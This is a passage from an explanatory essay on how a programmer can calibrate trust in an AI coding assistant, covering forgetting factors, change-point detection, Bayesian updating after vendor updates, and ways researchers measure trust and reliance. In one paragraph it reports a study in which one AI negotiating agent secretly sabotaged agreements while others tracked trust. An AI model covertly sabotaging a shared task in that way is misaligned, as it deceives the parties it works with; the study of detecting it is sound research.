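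More generally, a memory of *m* tasks caps the estimate at (m + 1)/(m + 2), so she can never skip a check if an error is more than *m* + 2 times as bad as having to check. If a bad migration is a thousand times as bad as a check, even a perfect record over the last ten tasks can't justify leaving migrations unchecked. She could raise the cap by starting from a better prior, perhaps because similar assistants usually get 95% of tasks right, but then much of her confidence would come from those assistants' records.

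Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested several forgetting factors on data from AI agents. Five agents negotiated 20 deals, and one secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the honest agents counted the others' cooperative and uncooperative acts, and a program turned the counts into trust scores with a forgetting factor of 0.9. The researchers then recalculated the scores with other factors. Honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 86.5% of cases with a factor of 0.5, 89.8% with 0.7, 91.0% with 0.9, and 89.8% with no forgetting.

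The difference between 91.0% and 89.8% is too small to be a strong argument for forgetting. The average gap in trust between the honest agents and the saboteur was widest with no forgetting, at 0.296, compared with 0.178 at a factor of 0.5. That makes sense because the saboteur had the same aim in all 20 negotiations, so early evidence about it stayed relevant. The test is also limited because the agents negotiated only under the factor of 0.9 and might have behaved differently under another.

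A forgetting factor can discount a result by its age as well as by the number of results that came after it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that AI agents maintain together, makes an agent's reputation decay with time, so that an agent has to keep taking part to keep its influence. Discounting by time is often better for a hosted assistant too. When the programmer comes back from a month's holiday, her log has no new results, but the vendor may have updated the assistant three times. If she discounts the log for each day or each update, her estimate moves back towards the prior while she is away, and she will check more when she returns.

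### What a short memory costs

Suppose instead that the update changed nothing and the assistant is still right 95% of the time. If the programmer goes by the last ten tasks, about 9% of the time she will see two or more failures by chance and start checking. Each needless check uses 1 unit and saves her an expected loss of 0.5, so she is half a unit worse off. Averaged over all tasks, she loses about 0.04 units per task.

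A long memory does no harm while the assistant is steady, but it can lead to large losses when the assistant changes. If reliability falls to 60%, a programmer who uses the full record will need about 31 more results before her estimate drops below 0.9 and she starts checking, assuming that unchecked errors soon come to light. She will lose about 90 units more on those tasks than if she had checked them. With a ten-task memory, she would start checking after about five tasks and lose about 15. The shorter memory saves her roughly 75 units each time the assistant gets this much worse, which outweighs the losses it causes in steady periods if such drops happen more than about once in 1,800 tasks. At 20 tasks a day, she would reach 1,800 in about four months of working days.

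That calculation favours a short memory because the drop is large and the assistant was comfortably reliable before it. A short memory does much worse when reliability is steady but slightly too low. An assistant with a steady 85% success rate needs checking, but in a run of ten tasks it will get at least nine right 54% of the time, and the programmer would then skip the check. In a log of 200 tasks, its success rate would reach 90% only about 3% of the time.

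### Gradual drift

The best length of memory has a simple formula if reliability drifts gradually. Suppose the assistant's reliability moves up or down at random with each task, by a small step of typical size *d*. Results also vary by chance even when reliability stays the same. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, results have a standard deviation σ of √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of success. When *p* is 0.9, σ is 0.3.

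An average over the last *n* results has a chance error of about σ/√n, which shrinks as *n* grows. Meanwhile, reliability typically wanders by about d√n over *n* tasks, so a longer average is more out of date. The two errors are equal when

n = σ/d.

If the assistant's reliability is near 0.9 and drifts by 0.01 per task, *n* is 0.3/0.01, or 30 tasks.

Engineers get nearly the same answer from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. After each result, the programmer would update her estimate by the rule

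new estimate = old estimate + K × (result − old estimate),

where *K*, the gain, is the share of each surprise that she takes on board. This is equivalent to a forgetting factor of 1 − *K*. Once the filter has settled, the best gain satisfies

K²/(1 − K) = d²/σ².

When drift is slow, *K* is therefore roughly *d*/σ, the square root of the ratio of drift variance to observation variance. In the example it is about 0.033, which corresponds to a forgetting factor of 0.967. If her estimate is 0.900, a success raises it to 0.903 and a failure lowers it to 0.870.

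The update rule is a step-by-step version of the differential equation for trust after a fault, with a time constant τ of about 1/*K*, or 30 tasks. If τ were below 30 tasks in this example, the programmer's trust would change mostly because of luck, so a smaller τ is not always better, although the earlier account of temporal specificity might suggest that it is.

A forgetting factor of 0.9 would suit an assistant whose reliability drifts very fast, by about three percentage points per task. If it drifted by 0.1 points per task, the best memory length would be about 300 tasks. With no drift, every result in the record should count equally, so each new result changes the estimate less as the record grows. Drift also limits how accurate any estimate can be. At one percentage point of drift per task, even the best memory length leaves a typical error of more than five points, while 200 results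 from a steady assistant with 95% reliability leave an error of about 1.5 points.

The programmer doesn't know *d*, but she can estimate it roughly from her log. If she divides the 200 old results into ten blocks of 20, a steady assistant should usually get 18 to 20 right in each. If some blocks have 20 right and others 14, its reliability has probably been changing. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recommends similarly comparing short-term with long-term behaviour to catch people who build up a good reputation and then exploit it, which is easier to do repeatedly when only recent behaviour counts.

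### Rapid switching

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, showed that one should not always forget more of a system's past when the system changes faster. They modelled a system that moves between four hidden states, in which it succeeds with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0. At each step, it either stays in its state or moves to one of the others at random. They calculated how far an estimate with a forgetting factor would be from the true chance of success on the next task.

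Forgetting nothing was best when the system never changed state, and also when its chance of staying in the same state was below one half. In the second case, the system had probably left its current state by the time the results revealed it, so the long-run average was a better guide than recent results. Forgetting helped between these extremes, when the system stayed in one state long enough for its recent results to matter. For example, a system with a 0.99 probability of staying in the same state at each step remains there for 100 steps on average. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly infrequent, and that even then the results are very sensitive to the choice of forgetting factor.

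Two faults at Anthropic in 2025 illustrate the difference. The routing fault persisted for the users it affected, which favours relying on recent answers. The compiler bug came and went between requests, so one good answer did not show that it was gone. A user would have done better to average over all the answers since the trouble began.

### Sudden change

An update can suddenly turn an assistant that has stayed the same for weeks into a different system. A constant forgetting factor doesn't suit this pattern, because it discards results that are still good evidence between updates and keeps results that may no longer be relevant just after one.

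Statisticians handle sudden changes with change-point detection, a way of finding when results stopped fitting the old pattern. They keep the whole record until they find such a point, then drop everything before it and start a new estimate.

A very simple way to detect a change in the assistant's reliability is to suspect one after two failures in a row. If the assistant steadily succeeds at 95% of tasks, this rule gives a false alarm once every 420 tasks on average. If its success rate falls to 60%, the alarm comes after about nine tasks on average, but if it falls only to 85%, the alarm takes about 51.

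The cumulative-sum test, which factories use to monitor quality, makes better use of the evidence. The programmer keeps a score that starts at zero and never goes below it. After each task, she adds the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the result is from a bad version as from a good one. If a good version is right 95% of the time and a bad one 60%, a failure is eight times as likely from the bad version, so each failure adds 2.08 and each success subtracts 0.46. If the alarm is set at 4, two failures in a row will trigger it, and so will three failures in seven tasks. The four failures in her first ten tasks after the update would trigger it whatever order they came in.

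To use the test, she has to decide in advance how poorly a bad version would perform and how many false alarms she will accept. But she does not need to know when the assistant changed, so the test is useful for unannounced changes like Anthropic's server faults, provided she checks enough of the work to notice failures.

### Discounting the old record after an update

When the programmer knows the date of an update, she can do better, because she knows where to look for a break. She can start with the probability that the update left the assistant's skill intact, which she might put at 90%, since two of the vendor's 20 updates were bad.

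Multiplying the old results by 0.9 would still give them too much weight. It leaves 171 successes and 9 failures, far more than the ten new results, so the estimate after six successes out of ten is still 0.93. The 90% was her view before she saw any results from the new version, and she has to revise it once she sees them.

Suppose that an intact assistant gets 95% right and that a changed one could have any reliability, with all values equally likely. An intact assistant would get exactly six out of ten right with a probability of about 0.001. For a changed assistant, the probability is 1/11, or about 0.09. The results are therefore 94 times as likely if the assistant has changed. The odds that it is intact, which started at 9 to 1 in favour, fall to about 10 to 1 against, or a probability of 9%. Her estimate for the next task is then

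0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.58 ≈ 0.62,

where 0.58 is the Beta estimate from the ten new results alone.

The table compares this method with the others for different numbers of successes after the update, again assuming that failures are spread evenly within each version's results.

| Right out of ten since the update | Full record | Last ten only | Forgetting factor of 0.9 | Chance that the skill is intact | Estimate allowing for a break |
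|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 97% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 88% | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 51% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 9% | 0.62 |

If eight of the ten tasks were right, a programmer who used the last ten tasks or the forgetting factor would check the next one. A programmer who allowed for a break would attribute the two failures to chance and skip the check, though she would check if only seven were right. If the new version does well, the old record regains nearly all its weight, which cannot happen with a forgetting factor.

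The first result after an update can matter a lot. Before she sees any work from the new version, her estimate is 0.905, just above the threshold for checking. If the first task fails, the probability that the skill is intact drops to 47% and her estimate drops to 0.63. Without an update, the same failure would have lowered an estimate based on 200 results by less than one percentage point.

These figures depend on the starting probability of 90%, which comes from only 20 updates. Engineers who certify software face a similar difficulty. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor who cannot justify one exact prior considers every prior that fits the beliefs she can justify and adopts the most pessimistic result. It mentions work from 2020 that applied the method to systems that replace older ones.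 The programmer might likewise say only that the chance of an intact skill was between 50% and 95%. With six right out of ten, her estimate is at most 0.65 for any starting probability in that range, so she should check. With eight right, her estimate would be 0.84 if she started from 50%, so to be cautious she should keep checking.

She should also look at which tasks failed. The old version got almost 99% of routine changes right but only 80% of database migrations. If all ten new tasks were migrations, the old version would have got six or fewer right about one time in eight, so the poor results would be only weak evidence that the update did harm. She should still check the next migration, because 80% was already below her threshold, but she would have no good reason to start checking routine changes.

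Other people's results can be discounted in a similar way. Jøsang and Ismail give a report less weight if its source has been less reliable. Suppose a colleague reports that the new version got 38 of his 40 tasks right, and the programmer has checked eight of his earlier reports and found them all accurate. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, his 40 results count as about 6.4 of her own. If she had no experience of his reports, they would count for nothing. That seems too harsh for a colleague, but it may be sensible for anonymous reviews.

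All of these methods work better if the programmer records the date, version and type of task for each result, and not just a running average. For example, Anthropic published the dates of its 2025 faults only afterwards. A programmer with a dated log could then have excluded the results from those days, leaving a fairer record of how the model worked once the faults were gone.

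## How is performance-based trust measured?

The programmer's log helps her work out how far she should trust the assistant, but it does not record how far she does trust it. To find out whether her trust follows the assistant's performance, a researcher has to measure each separately and compare them. Many studies measure only trust. Wischnewski and colleagues found over 1,000 papers and kept only 96, partly because they required each study to compare people's trust with what the system could do. They noticed that many medical studies tried to raise users' trust regardless of the system's abilities.

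### Questionnaires

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust. Among questionnaires with a cited source, researchers most often used a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People usually rate its 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will have a harmful outcome. Seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable, that it has integrity, or that the person is familiar with it. The researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and combines all 12 ratings into a single score.

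The checklist covers more than performance. If the update makes the programmer's assistant much worse, she might lower her ratings by three points on the four statements closest to performance, which say that the system is dependable and reliable, that she is confident in it and that she can trust it. But she has no new reason to think it deceptive and is as familiar with it as before, so her other eight ratings might stay the same. Her average would then fall by only one point. Some questionnaires, such as the nine-statement Trust in Automated Systems Test, score the system's performance separately from the user's understanding of it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers used such distinctions in their analyses.

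Kohn and colleagues also report that the checklist is less sensitive than some other measures and biased towards positive answers. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is the opposite of trust, as a single score implies, or a separate attitude that a person can hold alongside trust.

In 2025, McGrath and colleagues tested the checklist on current AI applications and developed a three-item version. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, scores on both versions changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was. Scores on the short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The review adds that a high or low score alone cannot show good judgement. If the programmer scores 6 out of 7, her trust may be well calibrated or far too high, depending on how trustworthy the assistant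 is.

A questionnaire that people fill in once, at the end of an experiment, also cannot show whether their trust changed when the system's performance did (temporal specificity). Suppose two programmers both score 5 on Friday. One would have scored 5 all week, and the other 7 on Monday and 2 on Wednesday, after a bad update. A researcher who sees only the Friday scores cannot tell that the update affected only the second programmer's trust. Asking people on Friday how they felt on Wednesday is a poor substitute, because they may misremember.

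### Repeated ratings

Researchers can follow trust over time by asking one short question repeatedly. Lee and Moray did this in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each of 60 trials, including two in which a pump failed to respond properly.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used the method with more frequent failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, in 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial the participant chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. The participant then learned whether that choice was correct. With only two pictures, this also revealed whether the aid had been right. Finally, the participant marked a point on a line from "I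 don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a number from 0 to 100. They calculated

trust adjustment(i) = trust(i) − trust(i − 1),

where i is the number of the trial. If someone's rating drops from 80 to 65 after the aid makes a mistake, the adjustment is −15. Forty ratings give 39 adjustments, each of which the researchers can compare with what the aid had just done.

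Frequent questions interrupt the work and may make people think more about trust. Asking only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last answer can reduce the interruption. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking single questions from tested questionnaires, because researchers very often write their own, which makes results hard to compare.

Ratings on Yang and colleagues' line can show when trust rose or fell, but not whether it was too high, because a rating of 70 does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 70% of the time. To measure overtrust, a researcher needs trust and performance in the same units, and could ask, "How many of the next 100 tasks will the assistant get right?"

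*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that measures trust, reliance and performance on comparable scales. About 100 people will sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with an automated partner that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Participants can change the partner's share of the work at any time, and the belt will stop every 20 pieces so that they can report their trust in the partner. The experiment will therefore measure separately how much people expect the partner to do, how much work they give it and how much it can do.

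### Behaviour

Many researchers infer trust from what people do. A computer can record every decision without interrupting anyone, and people cannot distort the record by describing themselves too favourably. But behaviour that looks like trust can have other causes, as these common measures illustrate.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the person's answer matches the system's | The person had already reached the same answer |
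| Delegation | How much work the person hands over | The person is too busy to do it |
| Intervention | How often the person takes control | The person prefers manual control |
| Verification | How often the person checks before accepting | A check is cheap, or a mistake would be serious |
| Decision time | How long the person takes to accept or reject advice | The problem is difficult |
| Response time | How long the person takes to react to an alarm or failure | The person is tired or distracted |

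A quick decision to accept a system's advice suggests trust, whereas a quick reaction to a system's failure suggests that the person was watching closely and trusted it less. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for response time and recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires.

Trust games measure a different kind of trust. A person receives money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a version in which the partner is an AI system and people start with 100 points. Someone who sends 60 and gets back 90 ends with 130. The game measures whether people expect the AI to be generous with points, so the programmer's company could learn little from it about whether she expects working code.

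Verification is closer to what the rule on present performance requires, but it is a coarse measure of trust. If an uncaught error is 10 times as bad as having to check, as assumed earlier, the programmer should check only when she expects the output to be right less than 90% of the time. If her expectation falls from 99% to 91%, she still has no reason to check, and a researcher who counts her checks will see no change in her trust. If it then falls to 89%, she should start checking everything.

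A researcher can learn more from verification by varying the penalty for checking. Suppose the programmer checks when the penalty is below 0.5 units and stops when it is higher. If she is weighing the penalty correctly against the risk of an error, she expects the assistant to be right about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.5/10 is 0.95. Some experimenters already impose a penalty, such as 30 seconds for each check.

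Averaging can also remove the information about timing that makes behavioural records useful. If the programmer accepts four of five recommendations, the researcher may report a "trust rate" of 0.8. The rate is the same whether the programmer refused the recommendation that followed a failure or one at random.

### Scoring the system's performance

To know whether trust is warranted, a researcher needs the correct answer to each task, called the ground truth. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because they used a collection in which crowd-workers had written the fakes.

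The score also has to come from the tasks the person faced. Schemmer and colleagues' AI adviser had an accuracy of 86%, but they chose the 16 reviews in the experiment so that it was wrong on half of them. Someone who expected it to be right 86% of the time would have been roughly correct about the adviser in general, but would have overestimated its accuracy on these reviews by 36 percentage points.

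Most experimenters don't have to measure performance, because they decide in advance when the system will fail. In one experiment by de Visser and colleagues, reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then to 50%, then to zero. The programmer's company can't control when its assistant fails, so it has to check finished work. It should choose that work at random, because a reviewer who checks only suspicious code will overestimate the assistant's error rate. Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate. If the assistant gets 90% of its tasks right, the success rate in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about seven percentage points.

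The answer key can also be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited the tests in coding benchmarks. Each score also needs a version and a date. If the company averages 100 results from before the update with 20 from after it, the programmer may appear to undertrust the assistant when she has correctly noticed that it got worse. These practical difficulties may help explain why Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed.

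### Comparing trust with performance

The most common test of calibration is whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose one assistant is right 60% of the time and another 90%, and users expect 85% and 95%, respectively. The users pass the test because they ranked the assistants correctly, even though they overestimate the worse one's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

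Some researchers instead calculate the correlation between trust and reliability. This measures how consistently trust rises and falls with reliability, but it can be high even when people overreact. If reliability goes from 70% to 80% to 90% and the reliability a user expects goes from 40% to 70% to 100%, the correlation is perfect, even though the user's expectation is 30 percentage points too low at first and 10 points too high at the end.

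Another approach is to calculate the best behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people looked for dangerous vehicles in images and were scored on speed and accuracy. They could check the images themselves or leave them to an automated aid. The researchers could calculate how many images a person should hand over, so handing over 18 might count as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. But this method still treats behaviour as trust, and someone might hand over 18 images just to save effort.

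The area under the trust curve is a measure associated with Desai and colleagues' research on robots. Researchers collect repeated trust ratings, plot them against time, and calculate the area beneath the line. Kohn and colleagues value this approach because it captures changes in trust and lets researchers compare trust with the system's reliability.

That comparison is necessary because people whose trust differs greatly can have the same area under their trust curves. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time for 20 tasks and 60% of the time for the next 20. One user expects exactly that, so the area under her curve is 20 × 95 + 20 × 60, or 3,100. Another user expects 77.5% throughout, and her area is also 3,100. Subtracting the area under the reliability curve doesn't distinguish them, because the second user's undertrust in the first 20 tasks cancels out her overtrust in the next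 20.

The researcher can avoid this by averaging the absolute size of the gap across tasks. The average gap is 0 for the first user, 17.5 points for the second, and about 4.4 points for someone who follows the drop five tasks late. This measure reflects temporal specificity, but the researcher should also look at the curve, since a short delay and a small constant error can produce the same average.

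### Relative reliance

Measures based on agreement may count a programmer as relying on the assistant when she reached the same answer by herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first without advice, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own.

Their measures ignore cases where the first answer matches the AI's. Of the remaining cases, they use those where either the person or the AI was right:

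relative AI reliance = (switches to correct AI advice) / (cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right)

relative self-reliance = (refusals to switch to wrong AI advice) / (cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong)

Suppose the programmer reviews 200 code changes that experts have classified as safe or unsafe. She judges each one alone, then sees the assistant's verdict and gives a final answer. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the assistant is right, and she switches in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. In 20 cases her first answer is right and the assistant is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 8 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40.

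She and the assistant disagree in 60 of the 200 cases, and she switches to its answer in 42 of those, or 70%. In the other 140 cases they agree, and she keeps her answer. Her final answers therefore match the assistant's in 182 cases, an agreement rate of 91%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the 70% figure the switch fraction and reports it alongside agreement and the two relative measures.

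Someone who always recognised which answer was right would score 1 on both relative measures. Someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would be expected to score 0.70 and 0.30. The expected total is 1 for any rate of random switching, so only a total above 1 is evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad. The programmer's total of 1.15 shows a little of this ability.

In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw no explanations of the advice scored 0.30 for relative AI reliance and 0.72 for relative self-reliance. These scores add up to 1.01 before rounding, so people who switched to the advice at random about 29% of the time would have done almost as well. The researchers, however, took the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

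The relative measures also leave out mistakes that the person and the AI share. If the programmer and the assistant both call an unsafe change safe, neither measure is affected, although this may be the mistake the company most needs to know about. The method suits reviews and diagnoses better than delegated work, because if the programmer had to write her own code before seeing the assistant's, she would save no time by using it.

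### Too much reliance or poor discrimination?

Low relative self-reliance does not always mean that someone relied on the AI too much. The programmer was right in 38 of the 60 disagreements, correctly accepting the assistant's answer in 30 and correctly refusing it in 8. She would have been right in 40 if she had always accepted it, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But 12 of her 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and 10 from refusing correct advice, which suggests that she relied on it too much.

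Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify this contradiction in earlier research and propose a resolution. They define reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

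Their method compares four scores:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always following either the AI or the person's first answers, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each of them is to be right, given what can be seen of the case.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score possible for someone with the same reliance level as the real person.
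- *B* is the real person's score.

The two losses, as shares of what the ideal decision-maker could gain over the baseline, are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Suppose 40 of the programmer's 60 disagreements concerned routine changes, where the assistant was right 35 times, and 20 concerned migrations, where it was right 5 times. Always accepting its answer gives a baseline of 40. The ideal policy is to accept its verdicts on routine changes and keep her own on migrations, which gives 35 + 15, or 50. She accepted 42 verdicts and scored 38. The best way to accept that many would be to take all 40 on routine changes and 2 on migrations, for an expected score of 49.

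Her reliance loss is therefore (50 − 49)/10, or 0.1, and her discrimination loss is (49 − 38)/10, or 1.1. She accepted about the right number of verdicts but chose the wrong ones, which is the problem described earlier as low functional specificity. Telling her to trust the assistant less would hardly help, but telling her that it is bad at migrations could help a lot.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the method to an earlier experiment on law-school test questions. The original researchers had suspected that people relied too much on the AI when it explained its answers. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

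The benchmark can be hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right about that exact text. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat each outcome in the data as though an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen it. This makes the benchmark too high, so some of the apparent discrimination loss may come from errors that nobody could have predicted. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together. The measure is also of little use when the AI is much better than the person at everything, because an ideal decision-maker can then gain almost nothing over the baseline.

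### Do questionnaires and behaviour agree?

Recent studies suggest that questionnaires and behaviour agree only partly as measures of trust, so one may not be a good substitute for the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire tended to follow the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed advice.

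However, the same study reports negative correlations within its groups, ranging from −0.17 to −0.35. Pooling groups can reverse a correlation if the groups with higher average trust also follow more advice, but the published correlations don't show that this happened here. Until someone explains the conflict, 0.425 is weak evidence that questionnaires predict behaviour.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI and recorded whether people changed their decision about an expert's advice after talking to it. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.209. People's decisions before the conversation were a much stronger predictor, at 0.479. If the finding about competence holds more widely, a questionnaire that mixes competence with goodwill will predict reliance less well than one about competence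 alone.

Interviews can show that people rely on a system they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI and criticised its mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". She used AI because nothing else was available at that hour, so a researcher who measured her trust by counting her requests would have overestimated it.

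Because trust is only one influence on reliance, questionnaire scores can correlate weakly with reliance even when the questionnaire is sound. A weak correlation means that neither measure can safely replace the other, so researchers who report "trust" should specify which one they used.

### Which measures can detect trust in present performance?

The design of the experiment matters as much as the choice of measure. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Pop and colleagues in which the system's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. By the end, the system was equally reliable for all three groups, but its record differed. The groups' trust would converge if people judged the system only on how it worked now, whereas if they averaged over everything they had seen, the group that started with a perfect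 system would continue to trust it more than the others did.

A questionnaire at the end of such an experiment could detect a lasting effect of the record, but not how quickly each group adjusted. To measure that, the researcher needs ratings from before and after the change, and enough of them to find when each group's trust shifted. Each rating should cover one kind of task, since a single rating of "the system" cannot show whether someone has lost trust only in its migrations. To separate performance from reputation, the researcher can keep the results the same and vary what people hear about the system.

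Behavioural records can also show the timing if the researcher keeps them in order and holds workload and stakes steady. Relative reliance and discrimination loss are better for testing whether people know which tasks a system does well, but they are too slow to detect a recent change in a reliable system. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the programmer needs at least 400 tasks to collect 20 cases where it was wrong and she was right, and the vendor may have updated the assistant several times by then.

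She could measure her own trust more simply. Before opening each piece of work, she would write in her dated log how likely she thinks it is to be right. She would check a random sample and add the results to the log. If her estimates for migrations stayed at 95% for two weeks after an update while half of the migrations she checked were wrong, she would know that her trust had not followed the assistant's performance and how large the gap was.

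## Does people's trust follow current performance?

People's trust loosely follows a system's performance. In experiments, trust usually rises after successes and falls after failures, and within a few dozen trials most people can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. But trust also depends on what people initially expected and on whether a mistake harmed them, and it tends to change less the longer they have used the system. Most experimenters have kept reliability constant, so they have learned more about how people get to know a steady system than about how people notice a change in reliability.

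### How long a fault affects trust

In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, operators ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. Their trust grew slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after the pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from earlier values. Trust on one trial depended on trust on the trial before, on the plant's output, and on whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form,

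T(t) = a·T(t − 1) + b·P(t) − c·F(t),

where T is trust, P is performance, F is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if not, and a, b and c are positive numbers that the researchers fit to the ratings. Suppose a is 0.7 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points. On the next trial, trust will still be 2.1 points lower than it would have been without the fault, then 1.5 points lower, then about 1.0, even if the pump works perfectly. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that the effects of a fault on trust spread over several trials.

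In this model, a fault lowers trust by c points whether the operator has used the pump for five trials or five hundred. Later researchers have disputed this.

Lee also found that a time-series model combining operators' trust, their confidence in manual control and their individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. The biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes to automation, so two operators who had seen the same faults and lost the same amount of trust might still have used the controllers differently.

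### Successes, failures and who got it right

Lee and Moray's operators saw very few faults. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, the automated aid was wrong in 4 to 12 of the 40 trials, depending on the group. Participants answered both before and after seeing the aid's advice, so the researchers could separate its mistakes from the participants' own. The table gives the average change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, and omits two combinations that hardly ever occurred.

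| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered trust by more than right advice raised it. Psychologists call this pattern a negativity bias, but it does not show that people overreacted to failures, because someone who kept an accurate tally of a reliable system's results would show it too. If an assistant has got 80 of 100 tasks right, one more success raises its average from 80% to 80.2%, while one more failure lowers it to 79.2%, a change four times as large. In the experiment, the average fall in trust was less than three times the average rise.

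The effect of the final answer is harder to defend. When participants had first answered correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 points if they ignored it. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, but people lost less trust when the mistake did no harm. A programmer who judges her coding assistant this way will be too lenient about bugs she catches in review, although they are just as informative about the assistant as bugs that reach her customers.

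Right advice also raised trust more when participants needed it. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the advice corrected a participant's mistake and by 1.2 when it only confirmed a correct answer. Some of this difference is reasonable, since advice is worth more to people who would otherwise have been wrong. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the participant had first been right, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

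By the last trial, people had learned to trust the more reliable aids more. Average trust was 57 for the aid with 70% reliability, 74 for the one with 80% and 82 for the one with 90%. But people kept some of their initial attitude. At the same reliability, someone who had scored 10 points higher on a questionnaire about trusting machines in general still gave a rating about 4.5 points higher after 40 trials.

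### Is there a minimum accuracy for trust?

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), asked 30 people to act as quality inspectors in a glass factory. A system's light indicated whether a glass was faulty, and they decided whether to pass or examine it. They then saw the glass's true condition, rated their trust in the system, and estimated its accuracy and their own. Each person completed 30 trials with each of seven systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

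After one trial, people's trust in the seven systems did not differ reliably. After five, average trust was already in the same order as accuracy, and by trial 25 it had stopped changing noticeably. Trust rose for systems above about 70% accuracy and fell for those below it. In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues put the threshold between 70% and 80%, based on an earlier experiment with 21 people and four systems in which trust declined with a 70% accurate system but not with an 80% accurate one.

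The picture-recognition experiment suggests a similar level. If trust falls by an average of 4.3 points after wrong advice and rises by 1.6 after right advice, gains and losses cancel out when the aid is right about 73% of the time. If most of the gains are only 1.2 points, because the person was already right, the figure is about 78%.

A system with less than 70% accuracy can still be worth trusting. The glass inspectors had only the light to go on, so a system with 60% accuracy was better than guessing, and they would have done best to follow it every time. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Wickens and Dixon that also put the limit of usefulness at about 70%, but the threshold in their own experiments may mostly reflect what participants expected. People who expect about 70% accuracy will raise their trust in anything better and lower it in anything worse. In both experiments, participants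 also began with a system that was always right, which may have made the later ones look bad by comparison.

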